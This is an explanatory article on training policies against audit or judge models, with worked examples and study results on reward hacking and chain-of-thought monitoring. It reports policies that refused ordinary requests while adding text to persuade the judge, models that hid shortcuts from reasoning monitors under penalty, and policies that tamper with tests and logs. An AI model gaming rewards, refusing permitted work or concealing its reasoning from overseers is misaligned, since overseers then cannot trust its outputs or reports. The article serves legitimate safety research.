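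This training also relied on an answer key, not just the weak critic, because the researchers kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) has a similar limitation. It trained a stronger version of Qwen3-8B on revisions written by the weaker base version, and the stronger model's average score reached 65.6%, compared with 63.8% for ordinary GRPO. But the weaker model wrote its revisions using critiques that drew on the correct answers.

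None of these experiments measures how many of a stronger model's errors a weaker one detects. Kong and colleagues come closer with a verifier trained from Intern-S2-Preview, which solved only 27% of the undergraduate proof problems, compared with 64.5% for GPT-5.5. After training, the verifier judged proofs by a range of leading models more accurately than GPT-5.5 did. A weaker model can therefore be the better judge, at least when it has expert annotations to learn from and a reference solution to read, though both may be unavailable for an unsolved problem.

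## Training a policy against an audit model

An audit model's detection rate describes only the traces in its test set. When its verdicts are used as a reward, training favours whatever traces the audit model approves, including flawed ones it misses. A kind of missed flaw that was too rare to affect the test score can then become common, which is a form of reward hacking.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why a judge that tests well can fail as a reward. A judge compresses many qualities into one score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may get the same score. Strong optimization also moves the policy towards outputs unlike those in the judge's training data, and the judge's scores are least reliable on such outputs.

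### How a rare error takes over

Suppose a policy simplifies fractions and gets a reward of 1 for every trace the audit model approves. In 99% of traces, the policy tries to divide the top and bottom by a common factor. The fractions are large, so it succeeds only 60% of the time, and the audit model catches every failure. In the other 1%, the policy cancels matching digits, and the audit model approves all of these traces because it mistakes the digit for a factor. On this policy's traces, the audit model has a detection rate of 97.5% and no false alarms.

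Dividing gets an average reward of 0.6, and cancelling gets 1. In a simplified model of reinforcement learning, each update multiplies an approach's share of the traces by $e^{r}$, where *r* is its average reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. The odds of cancelling therefore grow by a factor of $e^{1-0.6}$, or about 1.49, with each update.

| Updates | Traces that cancel digits | Average reward | Sound traces | Detection rate |
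|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.60 | 59% | 97.5% |
| 5 | 7% | 0.63 | 56% | 84% |
| 10 | 36% | 0.74 | 39% | 42% |
| 15 | 80% | 0.92 | 12% | 9% |
| 20 | 97% | 0.99 | 2% | 1% |

A developer who watched only the reward would think the policy had nearly mastered the task. The audit model hasn't changed, but its detection rate has collapsed because most of the traces it now checks contain the one error it can't detect.

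Cancelling spreads only because valid division earns less. If the policy always divided correctly, both approaches would earn 1 and cancelling would stay at 1%. The risk is therefore greater on hard problems. False alarms also increase the risk by lowering the reward for sound traces. With a false alarm rate of 30% on correct divisions, dividing would earn 0.42, and the odds of cancelling would grow by a factor of 1.79 per update.

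Real training combines many such pressures. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which of them make a trait more common.

### Judges that reason, used as rewards

In March 2026, researchers at Yale and Meta published *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, which tests what happens when policies train on different kinds of judge. They used gpt-oss-120b as a reference judge to score answers to a wide range of user requests from 0 to 9, and treated its scores as ground truth. They used these scores to train smaller judges, and later used the reference judge to evaluate the policies trained on those judges.

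The smaller judges were Qwen3 models of two kinds. Score-only judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, learned by SFT to give a score immediately. Reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, learned by SFT to reproduce the reference judge's reasoning as well as its score. They then trained by GRPO with the reward

$$1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81},$$

where $\hat{s}$ is the judge's score and *s* the reference judge's. This second stage mainly reduced badly formatted outputs, from 5–10% to under 1%.

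The researchers used the judges' scores to train versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. These policies answered without writing out their reasoning, so the judges scored answers rather than reasoning traces, but using an audit model as a reward also pushes a policy toward whatever scores well.

Nearly every policy eventually got close to the maximum score of 9 from the judge it trained on, but the reference judge's scores for policies trained on score-only judges rose at first and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but no judge size prevented the fall, and neither did a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The reference judge's scores for policies trained on the 4B and 8B reasoning judges rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

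The judges' results on a fixed test set didn't predict this split. The table shows each judge's agreement with the reference judge, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (similar to kappa) and multiplied by 100.

| Judge used in training | Agreement on fixed test set | Reference judge's final scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics from the reference judge | 89.7 | Low |
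| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, SFT then reinforcement learning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, SFT then reinforcement learning | 89.3 | High |

The 14B judge with rubrics had the best agreement but still led to reward hacking. The two 4B judges were less than a point apart in agreement, yet the policies trained against them scored very differently.

### What the high scores meant

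When the researchers read about 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained on the 4B reasoning judge, they found that it had stopped doing the tasks. It refused ordinary requests and added text that presented the refusal to the judge as correct. The reference judge gave such outputs high scores, which is why the table seems to show that a judge trained on the reference judge's reasoning is safe to use as a reward.

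Policies in the researchers' preliminary experiments had produced outputs aimed at manipulating the judge, so the judge's prompt already contained a rule and formatting safeguards against them. The researchers then rewrote the prompt to target this particular pattern, but the reference judge still failed to detect it.

The policy also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answer with a baseline model's. It scored 89.6% on creative writing, between OpenAI's o3 (92.4%) and DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%). Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, within two points of o3 on both. It also relied on text aimed at the judge, such as made-up requirements that its own answer met.

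These scores show that the exploit worked on a different judge, with a different scoring format and different requests, not that an 8-billion-parameter model can write as well as o3. The transfer was limited, since the first policy scored only 39.1% on hard prompts and the policies trained from Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark.

Training a judge on the reference judge's reasoning may also appear to help because the judge copies the reference judge's blind spots along with its reasoning. A policy that exploits one judge would then exploit both, and the reference judge would expose reward hacking only where its mistakes differed from the training judge's. GPT-4.1 may have been vulnerable partly because OpenAI developed both it and gpt-oss-120b.

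The same doubt applies to the study's finding that longer reasoning makes a better judge. Judges that reasoned for about 980 tokens led to higher reference scores than judges that used 43 or 200, but the higher scores could reflect a more effective exploit.

Training on a judge's scores sometimes turns out better. DeepSeekMath-V2's proof generator was trained on a verifier's scores, and human experts gave its competition proofs high marks.

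### Rewarding arguments and penalizing signs of intent

Developers can use an audit to reward valid arguments or to penalize signs of bad intent. The risks differ because the trace has a different role in each case.

When a policy writes a proof, the trace is itself the final output. If an audit model objects to an unjustified step and training leads the policy to justify it, the proof is better, regardless of what happened inside the policy. The danger is that the audit model approves bad proofs, which independent experts can check for by reading the proofs themselves.

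When an audit model looks for cheating or deception, it uses the policy's reasoning trace as evidence. Penalizing the policy for what appears in the trace can remove the evidence without changing the behaviour. Suppose a coding policy earns a reward of 1 for passing a set of tests. Honest attempts pass 60% of the time, while a shortcut that doesn't solve the problem always passes. The developer subtracts 0.5 whenever the trace mentions a shortcut.

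| Behaviour | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Shortcut, mentioned in the trace | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 | 1 |

Without the penalty, the policy gains nothing by leaving the shortcut out of its trace. With the penalty, an honest attempt gets more reward than a shortcut the trace discloses, but a shortcut the trace omits gets the most. Training will therefore favour undisclosed shortcuts if the policy ever produces them, and the traces will contain fewer and fewer shortcuts for the audit model to find.

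Google saw this happen by accident. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

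| Measure | Change over training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone monitoring only the wording of the reasoning would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased. If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start (11 silent), there were 126 at the end (46 silent).

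In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, hacking-related mentions stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the decline. The comparison is weaker evidence about why hacking itself increased. Shortcuts earned reward, so hacking could have increased without the penalty.

One way to limit the conflict is to have the policy reason first and then write up its argument separately. The audit model can reward the written argument, while the earlier reasoning stays unscored and available as evidence.

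### Do traces report a model's reasons?

Leaving a trace unscored preserves evidence only if the trace reflects the model's reasons. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace faithful if it reflects the information that the model relied on for its answer, and treats validity as a separate question. If a model gets 1/4 from 16/64 by cancelling the sixes, a trace that describes the cancellation is faithful but invalid. If the model remembers the answer and then writes that it divided the top and bottom by 16, the trace is valid but unfaithful. An audit model that checks whether the argument is valid would reject the first trace and approve the second.

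*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether 12 open-weight reasoning models acknowledged being influenced by hints. It added hints, such as a user's opinion or information in the question's metadata, to 498 multiple-choice questions and examined the 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer. In these cases, the share of reasoning traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted this rate better than model size did. Across all models, the rate was only 53.9% for hints that appealed to sycophancy.

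These rates depend on how researchers define an acknowledgement. Young notes that three methods of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. An audit model that reads only the final answer would therefore miss much of the evidence.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested whether a model's reasoning trace affects its answer. They asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, that included a particular item over 99% of the time. When they started the model's reasoning with an inserted reason to leave that item out, it appeared in only 7% to 44% of lists, depending on the model and the kind of reason.

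The researchers then asked the models why they had left the item out. The models disclosed the inserted reason in 1% to 18% of responses when it was openly hostile to humans, and in 14% to 71% when it sounded plausible. The researchers asked this after every response with an inserted reason, even if the item was still in the list, which probably lowers the rates, especially for DeepSeek-R1. Still, the results suggest that a trace written before the answer is better evidence than an explanation requested afterwards.

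Traces also seem more reliable on some tasks than on others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task, but that models keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes traces that contribute to the model's computation from those that justify an answer after the fact. A plan for a complicated deception may therefore be easier to find in a trace than the influence of a simple hint.

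Even if training doesn't penalize a model's written reasoning, that reasoning may become weaker evidence as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models perform without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write in it. Base models that predict text better could do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over it. OpenAI describes both measures as imperfect but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

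### Defences and the evidence for them

One defence is to keep retraining the audit model on newly labelled traces from the current policy. In the fractions example, the number of traces that cancel digits in a sample of 200 would rise from about 2 at the start of the policy's training to about 14 after five updates and 71 after ten. Reward hacking therefore supplies more of the examples needed to correct the audit model. The labels have to come from people or another reliable source, because the audit model would approve every trace that cancels digits.

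The evidence for refreshing is limited. Shao and colleagues retrained their verifier as DeepSeek's proof generator improved, but their results are for the whole system. The Yale and Meta researchers suggest training judges on adversarial outputs, updating rubrics and combining several judges, but did not test these ideas. They tried rewriting the judge's prompt without success, which suggests that describing an exploit to a judge may not be enough. Wang and colleagues warn that a judge and a policy that adapt to each other often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

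Developers can also hold back a judge that never supplies rewards. In the Yale and Meta study, the reference judge exposed the policies trained on score-only judges, but it missed the exploit used by the policy trained on a reasoning judge. A held-back judge is probably most useful if it has a different developer and had no part in training the audit model. Developers should not use it to choose between versions of the policy, because that would favour versions that exploit it.

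Having people read a random sample of traces provides a more independent check. If a share *q* of traces uses an exploit that readers would recognize, the chance that a sample of *n* traces contains no examples of it is $(1-q)^n$. A sample of 100 traces would miss an exploit 37% of the time if 1% of traces used it, but only 0.6% of the time if 5% did. This check works well for obvious exploits, such as refusing ordinary requests, but less well for subtle errors in a long proof.

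Tools can make a verdict depend less on how convincing a trace sounds. If a trace contains the claim that 13/39 equals 1/9, a calculator will show the error however well the trace is written. RADO lost its lead over simpler training methods when Tan and colleagues removed its tools. But tools check only part of a trace, and the policy must not be able to alter them, since Wang and colleagues describe policies that rewrite tests or tamper with logs.

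For audits of intent, the main defence is to keep some traces out of training. Google's comparison run is the most direct evidence that this helps. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend monitoring traces alongside other safety methods. They also urge developers to consider how their decisions affect what traces reveal, because this evidence may be fragile. An audit model can still flag unscored traces for people to investigate. But if developers respond to each flag by changing the training until the flags stop, they may select for hidden behaviour just as a direct penalty would.

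It may also be possible to repair traces that have become less informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards traces for carrying information about the model's output, without labels or a monitor. The method improved monitoring on three models with degraded traces, including one trained against a monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose traces had not been degraded. However, a trace can be informative about an answer without giving the real reason for it. For example, if a model is simplifying 16/64, a trace that states 1/4 at the start predicts the answer perfectly but doesn't show whether the model divided both numbers by 16 or cancelled the sixes.
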